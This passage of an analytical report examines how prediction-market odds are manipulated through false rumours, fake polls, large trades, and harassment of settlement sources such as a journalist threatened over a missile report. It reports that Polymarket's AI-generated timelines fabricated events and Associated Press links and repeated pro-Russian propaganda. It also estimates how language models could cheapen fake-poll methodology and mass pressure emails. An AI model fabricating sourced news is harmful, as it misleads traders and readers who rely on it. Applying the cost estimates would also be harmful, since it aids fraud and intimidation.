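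Other figures make it doubtful that the rumour caused the rise. Polymarket offered the same bet with several deadlines, and *Polymarket’s 5-cent signal* (CoinDesk, 2026) found that the contract on Netanyahu leaving by 31 March stayed at about 4 to 5 cents throughout. If traders had believed he was dead, that contract should have risen by about as many points as the other, since a confirmed death in March would pay out on both. It barely moved, so belief in the rumour can explain only a little of the 15-point rise. Some buyers may have expected a cover-up lasting beyond March, but that is a very specific theory to bet on.

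The contract for December also stayed high after the rumour had collapsed. It was at about 42 cents around 15 March, judging by a snapshot from the tracking site Polyguana's *Netanyahu out by...?*, 39.5 cents in late March, according to the betting guide *Netanyahu Out by When?*, and 44 cents by mid-April, according to Polymarket's *Netanyahu out by...?* (2026). If the rumour of Netanyahu's death had raised the price, the price should have dropped when he turned out to be alive. His corruption trial, a fragile coalition and an election due by late October are more likely reasons for the high price.

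The $9 million cannot have gone mainly into the December contract, the one that rose, because traders had exchanged only about $1 million on it by late March, compared with about $100 million on the March contract. Trading volume also overstates new money, since it counts a contract again each time it changes hands. The rumour probably drew many people to a low-priced, unlikely bet without convincing traders overall.

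A true report in the same war had a very different effect. Polymarket's contract on Khamenei leaving office by 31 March had traded between 25 and 50 cents for two months, then went straight to a dollar when Iranian state television confirmed his death. Harry Crane, a statistics professor at Rutgers University, told CoinDesk that prediction markets resist propaganda because their rules tie each outcome to sources that people can check. But he accepted that a coordinated campaign could move a market, especially a small one, and the December contract was small.

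Goldenberg names nobody who made money, and the best-documented bet lost nearly everything. A newly created account paid about $178,000 for about 3.8 million contracts on the March deadline, at 4.7 cents each, and would have received $3.8 million if Netanyahu had left office in time. The size of the bet made people wonder whether the buyer had inside knowledge, according to Briefly's *Fake or real, the "inside traders" on Polymarket are great engagement bait*, which quotes an article in *The Verge*. The holding fell to about $1,889, according to AllMind's summary of the same article. Whoever sold those contracts kept the $178,000 when the deadline passed, and could have done so by doubting the rumour, without having spread it.

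### Selling before the correction

A trader who had bought either Netanyahu contract before the rumour could have profited by selling it after the price rose, whether or not Netanyahu later left office. If 27 cents was a fair price for the December contract before the rise, Netanyahu had a 27% chance of leaving by then. A buyer who held the contract until settlement would gain 73 cents 27% of the time and lose 27 cents otherwise, breaking even on average. If he sold at 42 cents, he would make 15 cents a contract whatever happened afterwards. That profit would come from the next buyer, who would have overpaid and would lose 15 cents on average, as in a pump-and-dump.

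He would still have had to find those buyers. With $10,000 he could have bought about 37,000 December contracts at 27 cents and sold them at 42 cents for a profit of about $5,550. But if Polymarket opened this contract with the others in July 2025, its average trading by late March was only about $4,000 a day. His purchase would have equalled two and a half days of trading and would probably have raised the price before the rumour started. On one day in late April only $3,200 was traded, according to the tracking site Orrery's *Netanyahu out by...?*. At that rate he would have needed almost five days to sell, even if nobody else was selling. Trading was probably heavier at the height of the rumour, but a profit of half that amount, about $2,800, still seems a generous estimate.

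The March contract was much easier to trade. Polyguana's snapshot shows it at 3 cents, while the large account paid an average of 4.7. Someone who put in $10,000 at 3 cents and sold at 4.7 would have made about $5,700, a gain of 57%, on a difference of only 1.7 points in the odds. CoinDesk reasonably described the market as unmoved. The large account alone bought more than eleven times as many contracts as that trader would have had to sell. However, it isn't clear that the 3-cent price came first, and small random changes in the price of a cheap contract produce percentage gains and losses just as large.

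The table compares what $10,000 would have earned in each market. It counts only the first move in Bitcoin, because profiting from the later fall would have required a second trade.

| Position taken beforehand | Price move | Gain at the best prices | Gain from half the move | Trading in that market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short S&P 500 futures, Pentagon photograph | 0.29% fall | $29 | $15 | over a million contracts a day |
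| Bitcoin, false approval | 2.1% rise | $214 | $107 | billions of dollars a day |
| Netanyahu out by 31 March | 3 to 4.7 cents | $5,700 | $2,800 | about $100 million in total by late March |
| Netanyahu out by 31 December | 27 to 42 cents | $5,550 | $2,800 | about $1 million in total by late March |

Borrowing narrows the gap a little. If a futures trader has to put down 6% of the value of his contracts, he can control about $167,000 of the index with $10,000, and a 0.29% fall earns him about $480 at best. He can also trade much larger amounts, whereas the markets where false news earns the highest return per dollar can absorb the least money. A $100 million short position would have earned about $145,000 from half the Pentagon dip, but nobody could have put even $1 million into the December contract without moving the price against himself.

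The time available to take a profit also differed. Someone trading on the false Pentagon report had a few minutes before the index recovered. Someone holding the March contract had several days, because the rumour persisted after each denial, but the contract lost value every day that Netanyahu remained in office. By late March it was worth about a tenth of a cent, so anyone who waited for proof that the rumour was false would have lost almost the entire stake. A trader who sold the S&P 500 short at the start and held the position would have roughly broken even by the end of the morning.

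Traders who recognise a false story can profit by taking the opposite side. Someone who bought the S&P 500 at its low, or sold the March contract to people who believed the story, did not need to spread false content or break any rule. The more such traders are watching, the smaller and shorter the price move will be, and the less an operator can earn. These traders need reliable information, so the news shown on the betting site itself matters.

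### Invented news beside the odds

Polymarket publishes AI-generated timelines next to some of its markets, with dated entries that link changes in the odds to news events. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University downloaded every timeline on markets with at least $1 million at stake, covering 152 markets and more than 65,000 entries. Columbia Journalism Review's *Polymarket’s AI is Feeding Users Fabricated Information* (2026) reports that many entries described things that never happened.

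One timeline entry falsely said that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic member of Congress, had announced a run for president in 2028. A later entry said that a fundraising shortfall had cut the price of her contract by 40%. Both cited the Associated Press (AP) and linked to pages that do not exist. The researchers sent the AP 353 such links from the timelines, and a spokesperson confirmed that none led to a real AP story. Almost a third of the markets with timelines contained false AP links.

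Some links in the timelines led to propaganda. On 23 May 2026, an entry on a market about a US agreement with Iran cited the *Financial Times* for the claim that the two countries had reached a deal. The *Financial Times* had reported only that they were "edging closer", and Trump put the chances at 50/50. The false claim came from the linked page on Pravda Trump, a site in a pro-Russian influence network. The timelines cited sites in that network more than a thousand times, and dozens of the links carried the name of a genuine outlet such as Reuters or the *Wall Street Journal*.

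Nobody has shown that these entries moved a price. An entry written to explain a change in the odds may appear only after the change, in which case it can't have caused it. It can still mislead people who arrive later. If someone pushes a contract's price down with a large sale, a timeline entry attributing the drop to an invented fundraising crisis makes the new price look reasonable, so other traders have less reason to buy the contract and bring the price back up.

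The timelines could also make a false story cheaper to distribute. The Tow Center found that the timelines' search results came from Linkup, a company that sells web search for AI programs, although it is unclear how Polymarket uses them. The pro-Russian site needed neither social media followers nor a hacked account to reach people who were deciding how to bet. There is no evidence that its operators held a position on the Iran market or wrote the page for Polymarket's users. But a trader who wanted to reach that audience would have needed only one article that the search tool picked up and the AI attributed to a trusted newspaper. The SEC hackers had paid up to $50,000 to make their false story appear to come from a trusted source.

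Polymarket labels the timelines experimental and says they are not trading advice and play no part in deciding who wins a bet. This last point protects settlement, but not someone who buys at a price based on a false story and sells when the price falls back. Polymarket did not answer the researchers' questions.

Polymarket has also spread false news on its social media accounts. On 3 August 2026 its main X account posted that New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, would require shoppers at city-owned grocery stores to show identification. According to Popular Information's *The “truth machine” is lying to you*, the claim was false and drew 19.6 million views, and Polymarket used the attention to advertise a bet on whether Mamdani would open such a store by the end of the year. The company could benefit from the attention without holding a position in that bet, since it wants people to trade on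 its site whichever way they bet.

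## Election betting markets, fake polls and large trades

An operator can move the odds in an election market by spreading a false claim or just by placing large bets. Someone who bets to impress voters, donors or journalists can treat any loss as a campaign expense. The 2026 race for mayor of Los Angeles had both a fake poll and a very large bet, although there is no proof that anyone intended either to manipulate a market.

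### The Median Strategies polls

In August 2026 a previously unknown firm called Median Strategies published fake polls on the Los Angeles mayoral race, the Democratic primary for governor of Wisconsin and the race for governor of Nevada. The Los Angeles poll gave the mayor, Karen Bass, a lead of about 12 points over Nithya Raman, her opponent in the November runoff. Bass shared it as evidence that her campaign was "gaining momentum", and the *California Post* reported it. On 17 August the firm admitted to the *Los Angeles Times* that the results were fake. *What to know about the fake election poll numbers shared and retracted* (Peoples, Thomson-Deveaux and Sweet, 2026), published by the Associated Press, reconstructs the episode.

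The firm consisted only of Rahil Prakash, a 21-year-old recent graduate. He told *The Guardian* that he wanted to see "if fake polls could really penetrate the ecosystem that easily", according to Mediaite's *21-Year-Old Reveals Himself as Author of Widely Reported Fake Election Polls*. Axios' *Synthetic everything is warping America* (2026) treats the polls as part of an "AI-enabled flood" of fabricated content, but does not report that Prakash used AI. Inventing a poll hardly requires it, since a poll can be just a few numbers and a short note on method.

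*The New York Times* and FiftyPlusOne, a website that collects polls, left the polls out of their databases because Median had not said who ran it and did not answer their questions. Social media accounts that gather polls shared them anyway.

Prakash denied betting on any of the races. Kalshi examined his account and found no such trades, and a Polymarket employee said he did not appear to have an account there, according to Michigan Public's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets*. The Polymarket check is weaker evidence, because people can trade anonymously on its overseas site. Dayen, the executive editor of *The American Prospect*, argues that the only reason to release a fake poll is to game a prediction market. But people faked polls before these markets were popular. In 2010 the political blog Daily Kos accused its own pollster, Research 2000, of supplying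 fraudulent results. Unless someone finds a trade, Prakash's explanation fits the evidence better than a betting motive does.

### How far the odds moved

Kalshi's spokesman called election markets "a filter for misinformation" and said they had "barely reacted at all" to the fake polls. The price data partly support this claim. Within 15 minutes of Median's Los Angeles post, Kalshi's contract on a Bass victory rose from about 63 cents to 65. On Polymarket, roughly 20 accounts bought thousands of Bass contracts six minutes after the post, in a market where the typical trade that week had been under $10.

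Dayen followed the prices for longer and found larger moves, especially on Polymarket. The contract there peaked on the morning of 17 August, before the *Los Angeles Times* exposed the poll.

| Bass contract | Price before | Price after | Gain on $10,000 at the best prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, first 15 minutes | 63 cents | 65 cents | $317 |
| Kalshi, up to its peak | 64.3 cents | 67.2 cents | $451 |
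| Polymarket, 12 to 17 August | 61 cents | 70 cents | $1,475 |

A price move of two or three cents is a weak reaction to a poll with a 12-point lead. Before the primary, a poll that traders trusted had raised Raman's chance of reaching the runoff on Kalshi by 16 points, to 34%. That was a different contract, but it suggests how far Kalshi's traders will move a price when they believe a poll.

Polymarket's nine-cent rise is harder to dismiss, but it took several days, so other news may have contributed. The Bass contract also started about three cents cheaper on Polymarket than on Kalshi, so traders who noticed the difference had a reason to buy it there whatever they thought of the poll.

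The Wisconsin and Nevada polls had no visible effect on the odds, but the Wisconsin result is poor evidence that traders recognised the poll as fake. Median's poll put Francesca Hong 23 points ahead of David Crowley, and Hong was already the clear favourite on Kalshi, so traders who believed the poll had little reason to change their minds. Both the poll and the market were wrong, as Crowley won by half a point.

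Dayen gives another example from Florida, where Angie Nixon won a Democratic Senate primary after never trading above 11 cents on Kalshi. He suggests one reason was the lack of polls. A candidate with an 11% chance should win about one time in nine, so one upset is weak evidence that the market was wrong. But if traders rely on polls, a fake one could mislead them more easily in a race with few real ones.

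### What a fake poll could earn

An operator who caught half of the Polymarket rise would have made about $740 on $10,000. This estimate is optimistic, because selling $10,000 of contracts to people who usually trade less than $10 at a time would take more than a thousand sales. If the operator risked a $50,000 fine on top of losing the profit, they would break even at a detection rate of about 1.5%.

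He could try more races. If he published 20 fake polls, bet $10,000 alongside each in turn, and one in three moved the odds as much as the Los Angeles poll did, he would make about $4,900. The one-in-three rate comes from only three polls, though. Each new poll would also give journalists another chance to ask questions, and Median's website lasted little more than a week.

Wedgewood Polls lasted much longer. *How a Fake Pollster May Have Hurt Real Candidates* (Greene, 2026) reports that the firm admitted in October 2026 to fabricating data, after FiftyPlusOne questioned it. Like Prakash, it called the work an experiment. *The New York Times* had cited about 15 of its polls since June, after the firm answered several inquiries, including who its pollsters were, how they drew their samples and who paid for the work. *How Wedgewood’s sham polls fooled the media* (Roth Smith, 2026) reports that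 Decision Desk HQ and Silver Bulletin also included Wedgewood's results in their polling averages.

Mary Radcliffe, who screens polls for FiftyPlusOne, had described this weakness in August. She told the AP that Median could have invented plausible answers to her questions and that she had to trust people to reply in good faith. A language model can write convincing explanations of sampling and weighting for someone who has never run a survey. Nobody has reported that Wedgewood used one, but AI could help a fake pollster more by writing these explanations than by inventing the numbers.

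A fake poll included in a polling average also reaches traders who never look at the pollster's name. If four genuine polls show a candidate leading by two points and a fake one shows her leading by 12, the average lead rises from two points to four. Greene does not describe any trading by the people behind Wedgewood, but someone who wanted to trade could have bought contracts before each release for months.

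### Pushing the odds with money

A trader who moves a price only by buying has trouble profiting from the move. Suppose he buys enough contracts to raise the price from 50 cents to 55, paying an average of 52.5 cents. If he then sells them all, he pushes the price back down and receives about 52.5 cents on average. He breaks even at best, and loses money if anyone else has sold in the meantime.

To profit, the trader needs other people to keep buying after he stops. Breen's *Prediction Market Odds Are Shaping Political Narratives, Raising Manipulation Questions* describes how this could happen. A large trade moves the odds, social media accounts or television programmes present the move as momentum, and the attention brings in buyers the trader can sell to. In that case, the trade itself serves as the misleading content.

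The best-known large bets came before the 2024 presidential election. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) cites a $45 million bet on Donald Trump by a French national, which Polymarket identified and which temporarily raised Trump's odds. Trump won, so the contracts paid out. If the trader paid an average of 60 cents per contract, he received $75 million, a profit of $30 million. Someone who simply expected Trump to win could have made the same bet, so the price movement doesn't show whether the trader also wanted to advertise Trump's chances. The bet is also a poor example of a campaign expense because he made money on it.

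A trader put more than $1 million on Spencer Pratt, a Republican with a large online following, in a Kalshi market related to the Los Angeles mayoral primary. Kalshi studied the trade and says it moved the odds for only nine seconds. Pratt came third, so if the trader held contracts on him winning or reaching the runoff until settlement, the whole stake was lost. That would be a very expensive way to advertise a candidate, though the trader may simply have expected Pratt to do well.

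Kalshi chose this example to defend its business, and a single trade in a busy market does not show how a quieter market would react. The price also returned to a level that proved too high, as traders can reverse the effect of one person's bet in seconds and still share a mistaken opinion for weeks. In the days before the vote, traders on both Kalshi and Polymarket favoured Pratt for second place, while the largest polls of likely voters had him third, according to Michigan Public's *Kalshi and Polymarket crack down on paid influencers claiming election fraud* (2026).

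As officials counted the votes and Pratt's odds fell, the commentator David Freeman shared a Kalshi post about them and asked whether California was "cheating to get Spencer Pratt out", according to LAist's *Kalshi and Polymarket crack down on paid influencers claiming election fraud*. The post carried a small label marking it as a paid partnership, which was part of the betting companies' programmes for paying influencers. Raman overtook Pratt as the count went on. People who had read the earlier odds as a neutral forecast could mistake an ordinary late change in the count for fraud, even if nobody had manipulated the price.

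### Why other traders should correct a false price

Manipulating a market creates a reward for anyone who trades against the manipulator. Suppose a contract is worth 50 cents, and a manipulator buys 100,000 of them while pushing the price up to 60 cents. He pays an average of 55 cents, or $55,000 in total. If 50 cents is the right estimate, the people who sell to him gain an average of five cents a contract, or $5,000 in total. The more he spends, the more others can earn by finding out what the contract is really worth, so a rich manipulator may make the market more accurate.

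*Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) traces this argument to laboratory work by the economists Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter, and to Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf's research on political betting. Rhode and Strumpf also tested it themselves by placing 15 bets on two related markets for the 2000 presidential election at the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small academic exchange. In an earlier racetrack experiment, Colin Camerer found that the effect of large bets disappeared within about 20 minutes, although he cancelled the bets after 12. By 2004, a well-known review of the field had concluded that manipulation had little effect on prices beyond a short transition.

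Correcting a manipulated price is a risky way to earn a modest return. To take the other side of the manipulator's 100,000 contracts, traders must put up about 45 cents per contract, or $45,000. They expect to make 11%, but half the time they lose the whole stake, and if the price doesn't fall back, they have to wait until the election to be paid. Someone who has only a few hundred dollars, or who is unsure of the true odds, will correct only part of the error.

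### How long a push lasts

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested whether trades can have a lasting effect on prices. They used 817 yes-or-no markets at Manifold, a site whose users traded in a currency that they could turn into charitable donations. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they randomly assigned each market to have "yes" contracts bought until the price rose by five points, "no" contracts bought until it fell by five points, or no trades made. News affected all three groups alike on average, so any lasting difference between them came from the trades.

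Right after the trades, the "yes" and "no" groups were ten points apart. If other traders had fully corrected the prices, the gap would have closed.

| Time after the trade | Gap between the groups | Share of the push remaining |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 7.5 points | 75% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 69% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 56% |

Most of the correction came early. To explain why it was incomplete, Rasooly and Rozzi use a model in which traders have limited money, dislike risk and may learn from the price. A trader who sees a price of 55% instead of 50% may conclude that other traders have better information. In their basic simulation, with 11 traders who did not learn from the price, about 40% of a five-point push disappeared and the rest remained. When traders based their beliefs entirely on the price, none of the push disappeared.

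Markets with outside information recovered faster. Where the forecasting site Metaculus covered the same question, traders reversed 47% of the push within a week, compared with 23% elsewhere, although this difference was only weakly significant. Traders reversed 33% of the push in markets with an above-average number of traders and 17% in the rest.

These markets were very small, with 27 traders on average, and the experimenters left out any that would have cost more than about $2 to move. A follow-up used 110 markets in a currency that users could exchange for dollars. The experimenters moved prices there by four points, at an average cost of $15.72. The gap seemed to close faster, but it was still visible after six days.

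A five-point push in a presidential market would probably not last as long as one in Rasooly and Rozzi's Manifold experiment. They suspect that very large price changes would look implausible and fade, but they also note that pushing a price back costs more in a big market, so the effect of market size is uncertain. The experiment is more relevant to small local elections. The Los Angeles market drew national publicity, but its typical trade was under $10, which makes it somewhat like Manifold's markets.

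Someone who wants to influence an election may not need the effect on the price to last 60 days. Two days is long enough for the higher price to appear in a campaign email, a television segment and a few newspaper articles.

Smart and colleagues studied larger traders by simulating a market of 100 ordinary traders, each with $100 to $1,000 and imperfect private information about a candidate's true support. They then added one rich trader who always valued the contract ten points too highly. The market was fairly robust, and he needed about 40% of all the money in it to cause a meaningful error. The well-informed traders profited from his mistake, as expected if markets correct themselves.

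Their equations give a simple rule for how far he can hold the price away from the truth:

price error = his share of the money × his own error

A trader with 40% of the money and a ten-point error moves the price by four points. In 2024, the money in the presidential markets reached hundreds of millions of dollars. If the total was $300 million, a trader with $45 million had 15% of it. If he rated Trump's chances 20 points higher than everyone else did, multiplying his share by that gap gives an effect of three points, which could matter in a race close to 50%.

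In the simulation, a modest tendency to copy the market price hardly slowed the recovery. When every trader copied the price completely, it recovered more slowly and swung back and forth.

The rule also suggests that false information can move prices more than money can. The simulated traders each received their own signal of the truth, so their errors largely cancelled out, but real traders read the same polls. When Smart and colleagues gave all the traders the same bias, the market's error grew with it. In their equations, a ten-point error shared by every trader moves the price by ten points, while the same error by one trader with a tenth of the money moves it by one. A fake poll that enters the main polling averages would come closer to the shared error if traders believed it, though most did not believe Median's.

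### What it costs to get a moved price into the news

Ibrahim and Zaki measured how often price moves are followed by news coverage. They linked 173.7 million Polymarket trades from 2024 and 2025 to 6,990 English-language articles that mentioned prediction markets. A language model, checked by two people, helped them find 1,582 sentences that quoted odds and match 918 of them to a particular market. They also found 44,976 sharp price moves, which they defined as changes of at least five points during bursts of mostly one-sided trading.

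In the days after such a move, articles on a market's subject quoted its odds about 33% more often than in the same market's ordinary weeks, and about 46% more often for political markets. The pattern held in both years for politics, sport, finance and cryptocurrency, but not for technology, culture or weather.

A single event can produce both the price move and the coverage. If a candidate withdraws, traders change the odds and journalists write about the race, without either group reacting to the other. About 74% of first citations came after the price move, but a trader can act on news before a newspaper publishes it. The size of the move also mattered less than Ibrahim and Zaki had expected, and the market's existing trading volume was nearly four times as strong a predictor of coverage.

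One estimate divides the amount of trading that normally accompanies a five-point move by the share of moves that journalists quoted within seven days. Popular markets took about 11 times as much trading to move as obscure ones, but appeared in the news about 12 times as often. The result was therefore similar for both, at $0.7 million to $1.0 million of trading per quoted move. For politics as a whole it was lower, at $455,000.

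A manipulator would lose only part of that money, because he can sell the contracts he bought. Suppose he buys from 50 cents up to 55, at an average of 52.5. Other traders push the price back to 50, and his own selling then lowers it to 45, so he receives an average of 47.5 and loses about 10% of his money. If he sells slowly and gets 50 cents, he loses about 5%. The table applies the 10% loss to the least traded and most traded fifths of the markets.

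| | Least traded fifth | Most traded fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Trading that accompanies a five-point move | $5,171 | $56,927 |
| Moves quoted in the news within seven days | 0.55% | 6.93% |
| Trading per quoted move | $940,000 | $820,000 |
| Loss per quoted move, at 10% | $94,000 | $82,000 |

These losses understate the cost of each additional quotation, because journalists would have quoted many of the odds anyway. If the price moves caused the whole 33% increase, only about a quarter of the quotations that followed them were extra, and each extra one would cost around four times as much, or between $330,000 and $380,000. If news events caused the entire increase, moving the price would buy no additional coverage. The trading estimates are also limited, because Ibrahim and Zaki could measure the effect of trading on price for only 43% of the contracts they examined, and they measured it from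 ordinary trading, not from deliberate attempts to move the odds.

The cost may have fallen since then. Almost all the articles in the study appeared before the prediction markets announced partnerships with news organizations. Kalshi announced partnerships with CNN and CNBC in December 2025 and with Fox in March 2026, and Polymarket announced one with Dow Jones, the publisher of *The Wall Street Journal*, in January 2026. If newsrooms now quote odds more often and the markets are no harder to move, a manipulator needs less trading for each price move that gets quoted.

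### Using the odds to persuade

Politicians already use favourable odds in their campaigns. When Eric Swalwell ran for governor of California, he told an audience that his campaign led "every poll, every predictive market", and he posted a Kalshi chart on X. Breen, who recounts the example, stresses that there was no sign of manipulation, but it shows why a supporter might want to improve a candidate's odds. The median five-point move in a political market was accompanied by about $20,750 of trading. If a supporter lost 10% of that, only 83 extra donations of $25 to the campaign would match the loss.

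Whether the odds change votes is much less certain. Eric Zitzewitz, an economist at Dartmouth College, told Breen that the greatest risk is probably early in a primary, when voters in one wing of a party are still deciding which candidate to unite behind. He sees less evidence that odds influence swing voters in a two-candidate race, and some observers think that high odds make a favourite's supporters complacent. US regulators argued in court that election odds could affect fundraising, morale and turnout, but an appeals court found too little concrete evidence of these effects.

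Richard Warr, a finance professor at North Carolina State University, is more worried about election day. Reputable pollsters usually publish nothing that late, but the odds keep changing, even when some polling stations have closed and others are still open. People would have few other figures to check a sudden move in the odds against, and the manipulator would need it to last only a few hours.

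The Atlantic Council applies the same reasoning to a scenario in which a foreign state moves the odds on another government's fall. A commercial parallel is a film studio that buys contracts on its own film having a successful opening weekend, then shows reporters the improved odds as a sign of public excitement. A state could also pick a divisive political question and use AI-generated video or text as supporting "evidence".

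Ibrahim and Zaki's results weaken one part of this argument, because independent journalists almost never quote the thin markets that a government could move most cheaply. But a government with its own broadcasters and networks of fake accounts does not need independent journalists to spread the price. Anthropic found that state media gave the operations it investigated their widest genuine reach. Audiences of those outlets could look up a real price on a public website, but they could not verify a forged document that way.

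A state could afford this scheme, which remains hypothetical. The full $0.7 million to $1.0 million of trading is close to the $600,000 a year that the Rybar operator proposed for a single campaign in Africa, and a government would get most of the money back if it sold its contracts in time.

The Atlantic Council, like Ibrahim and Zaki, wants journalists to treat odds as a claim made by particular traders. Ibrahim and Zaki suggest publishing the name of the exchange, the wording of the contract, the time, the recent trading volume and whether unusually one-sided trading had just moved the price. Readers could then distinguish a price that thousands of people had agreed on from one that a single buyer had set an hour earlier.

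## Interference with the source that settles a bet

A bettor who holds his contracts until settlement needs only the settlement source to show the outcome he bet on, so he does not have to persuade other traders to buy them. That source may be a map, a thermometer or, for a minor event, one journalist's report.

In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Polymarket listed a separate contract for each day on whether Iran would strike Israel. Struct's *Will Iran strike Israel on March 9*, a page on a trade-tracking site, gives the rules. For "yes" to win, a missile had to hit the ground in Israel. Intercepted missiles did not count, even if their debris caused damage. Official statements or a consensus of credible news reports would decide the result. If credible reports had not confirmed a strike within 48 hours of the contract's end date, "no" would win, even if confirmation came later. Payouts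 therefore depended on whether an explosion came from a whole missile or from pieces of one, a distinction that would matter little to most readers.

### The missile near Beit Shemesh

On 10 March an explosion shook Beit Shemesh, a city about 20 miles west of Jerusalem. Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of *The Times of Israel*, reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground and injured nobody. He posted a video of the blast on X. *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill* (Fabian, 2026) describes what happened over the next six days.

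Later that Tuesday, someone using the name Aviv emailed Fabian in Hebrew, claiming that the city and the ambulance service had corrected their reports and that only a fragment of an interceptor had fallen. Aviv politely asked him to update his article, or to explain if he knew otherwise. Fabian replied that, from what the Israeli military had told him, a warhead had landed, and that a fragment would not normally cause such a large explosion. On Wednesday, someone using the name Daniel made the same request more insistently. He wanted Fabian to change the wording to interceptor debris that night, and promised that Fabian would "gain a good source".

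Daniel's hurry fits the 48-hour rule, which allowed until the end of Thursday to confirm a strike. On Thursday morning he wrote again, claiming that *The Economist* was now quoting Fabian, but his screenshot came from *The Economic Times*, an Indian news site. Other strangers asked by email, Discord and X whether the article would change. Fabian looked up two of the X accounts, and both seemed to be involved in betting on Polymarket.

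One email contained only a picture of Fabian's exchange with Daniel, with an invented reply in which Fabian thanked Daniel, agreed that Israel had intercepted the missile and promised a correction. The same picture then appeared on X. Unlike the emails, the post could work without Fabian's cooperation, because it could mislead other traders and anyone with a say in the settlement into thinking he had withdrawn his report. If the post had raised the price of "no" contracts, holders could also have sold them at a profit before settlement.

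A few hours after Fabian told the gamblers on X to find a better hobby, a journalist at another outlet passed on an acquaintance's request that Fabian change the report. The journalist confronted the acquaintance, who admitted to betting on Polymarket and offered the journalist a share of his winnings for persuading Fabian.

The threats began shortly after midnight on Sunday 15 March. "Haim" sent WhatsApp messages giving Fabian half an hour to change the article. He wrote that if Fabian made his group lose $900,000, "we will invest no less than that to finish you". He said Fabian could instead end the matter "with money in your pocket". Haim mentioned Fabian's neighbourhood, parents and siblings, and set more deadlines during the day. Someone posing as a lawyer named Vered also phoned, claiming to represent a US company looking into Fabian's "manipulation" of the market. Fabian thought the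 caller sounded like a young man.

Fabian did not change his report. He went to the police, gave evidence and published his account. He told a reporter that he had wondered whether to give in, since the detail hardly mattered, but expected the bettors to come back with more demands, according to *The Philadelphia Inquirer*'s *A journalist reported a missile strike. Then came the death threats* (2026), reprinted from *The Washington Post*. CTech's *I knew I had reported accurately and would not change it* says that he never considered changing the report, but quotes him describing much the same thought.

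Polymarket condemned the threats, said it had banned the accounts of everyone involved and promised to give their details to the authorities. Its spokesperson did not answer when Fabian's newspaper asked whether Polymarket could help identify suspects or prevent similar pressure. Fabian told the newspaper *Calcalist* that the threats had stopped because he had published the story and the police had acted, and that the police knew who had sent them. Public reports since then mention no arrest or charge.

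Some of the early messages may have been sincere. The Israeli military's daily summary for 10 March did not mention a missile strike, and bettors on Discord had pointed this out. A journalist cannot easily tell a reader who has found an error from a bettor who wants one, especially in a first email.

### How much money was at stake

Estimates of the amount wagered range from $200,000 to $23.1 million, mainly because most of the trading took place after the missile had landed.

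| Contract and date of count | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March contract, end of that day | about $200,000 | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| 10 March contract, after several days of dispute | about $7.2 million | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| 10 March contract, Fabian's account of 16 March | over $14 million | Fabian |
| 10 March contract, after the threats stopped | $23.1 million | CTech |
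| 9 March contract, in total | $380,000 | Struct |

Fabian's figure is about twice the *Post*'s. One of them may have counted both sides of each trade, but neither explains its method. The trading data contradict CTech's description of the contract as one of Polymarket's most popular even before the incident. The contract for 8 March also drew only $666,000, according to Struct's *Will Iran strike Israel on March 8*. The dispute seems to have attracted most of the money.

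By 15 March the price of "yes" was 99.75 cents, according to Polyguana's *Will Iran strike Israel on March 10?* (2026), so "no" cost about a quarter of a cent. Buying 900,000 "no" contracts at that price would have cost $2,250 and paid $900,000 if the result had changed. If Haim's group bought that late, most of the $900,000 it accused Fabian of taking was winnings it never had. But the group may have bought earlier at higher prices, or Haim may have invented the figure to frighten Fabian. The two largest "no" positions that the *Post* identified would each have won about $400,000.

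A bettor who pays a quarter of a cent per contract breaks even, before other costs, if interference has a 1 in 400 chance of changing the result. Someone who bought "yes" at 99.75 cents could gain only a quarter of a cent but lose almost a dollar. Large "yes" holders therefore had good reason to resist any change, but they did not need to contact Fabian because his report already supported them.

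Even if Fabian had given in, the "no" bettors might still have lost. Polymarket had sent the dispute to the holders of UMA tokens, who could consider the video and other reports. The Next Web's *Polymarket’s $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*, about a different Iran contract, explains that the company keeps a contract open during a dispute, so latecomers are betting on how the vote will go. Ynet's *Bettors threaten lawsuit over Polymarket’s Iran deal ruling* adds that votes count by number of tokens, so a few large holders can decide the result. Voters on the losing side forfeit some of their tokens to the winners. This rewards people for voting the way they expect the majority to vote, and a published correction from Fabian would have given them an obvious answer to agree on.

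### What AI could have made cheaper

Nobody has reported that the bettors used AI. A language model could have written the requests in Hebrew and English, given each supposed reader a different style and perhaps avoided confusing *The Economist* with *The Economic Times*. A synthetic voice could have suited the invented lawyer better than the voice of the young man who telephoned. AI would have added little elsewhere. Anyone can alter a screenshot with ordinary software, and Haim boasted that finding Fabian's home and family had taken less than five minutes. The approach through a colleague depended on a real acquaintance.

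The labour saved by using AI would again have been worth little compared with the sums at stake. AI might have helped more by making the early requests convincing. Fabian answered both Aviv and Daniel before he knew why they were writing, and a well-documented request with a forged letter from the ambulance service might have worried him more than the threats did. In the operation that Anthropic linked to an Iranian exile group, the operator had already used a model to imitate a real activist in live conversations.

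Automation could also let one person send such requests about many contracts. Suppose a "no" contract costs a quarter of a cent and pays a dollar if it wins, and a polite email has one chance in 200 of changing the result to "no". Each contract then earns a quarter of a cent on average. A bettor who spends an hour on the email, valued at $6, needs 2,400 contracts to cover his time, and those cost another $6. If a model writes the email for a cent, he needs only four contracts. Even the larger position is tiny, so having to write by hand would not stop anyone with a serious bet. But an operator using a model could contact hundreds of reporters in the time that one careful email now takes.

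### The edited map of Myrnohrad

In November 2025, Polymarket users had bet $1.3 million on whether Russia would take Myrnohrad, a town in eastern Ukraine, by the middle of the month. The payout depended on an online map of the war from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a research organisation in Washington. Shortly before the bet settled, someone at ISW edited the map to show a Russian advance that had not happened. Polymarket paid the people who had bet on Russia, and the advance then disappeared from the map, according to 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting*.

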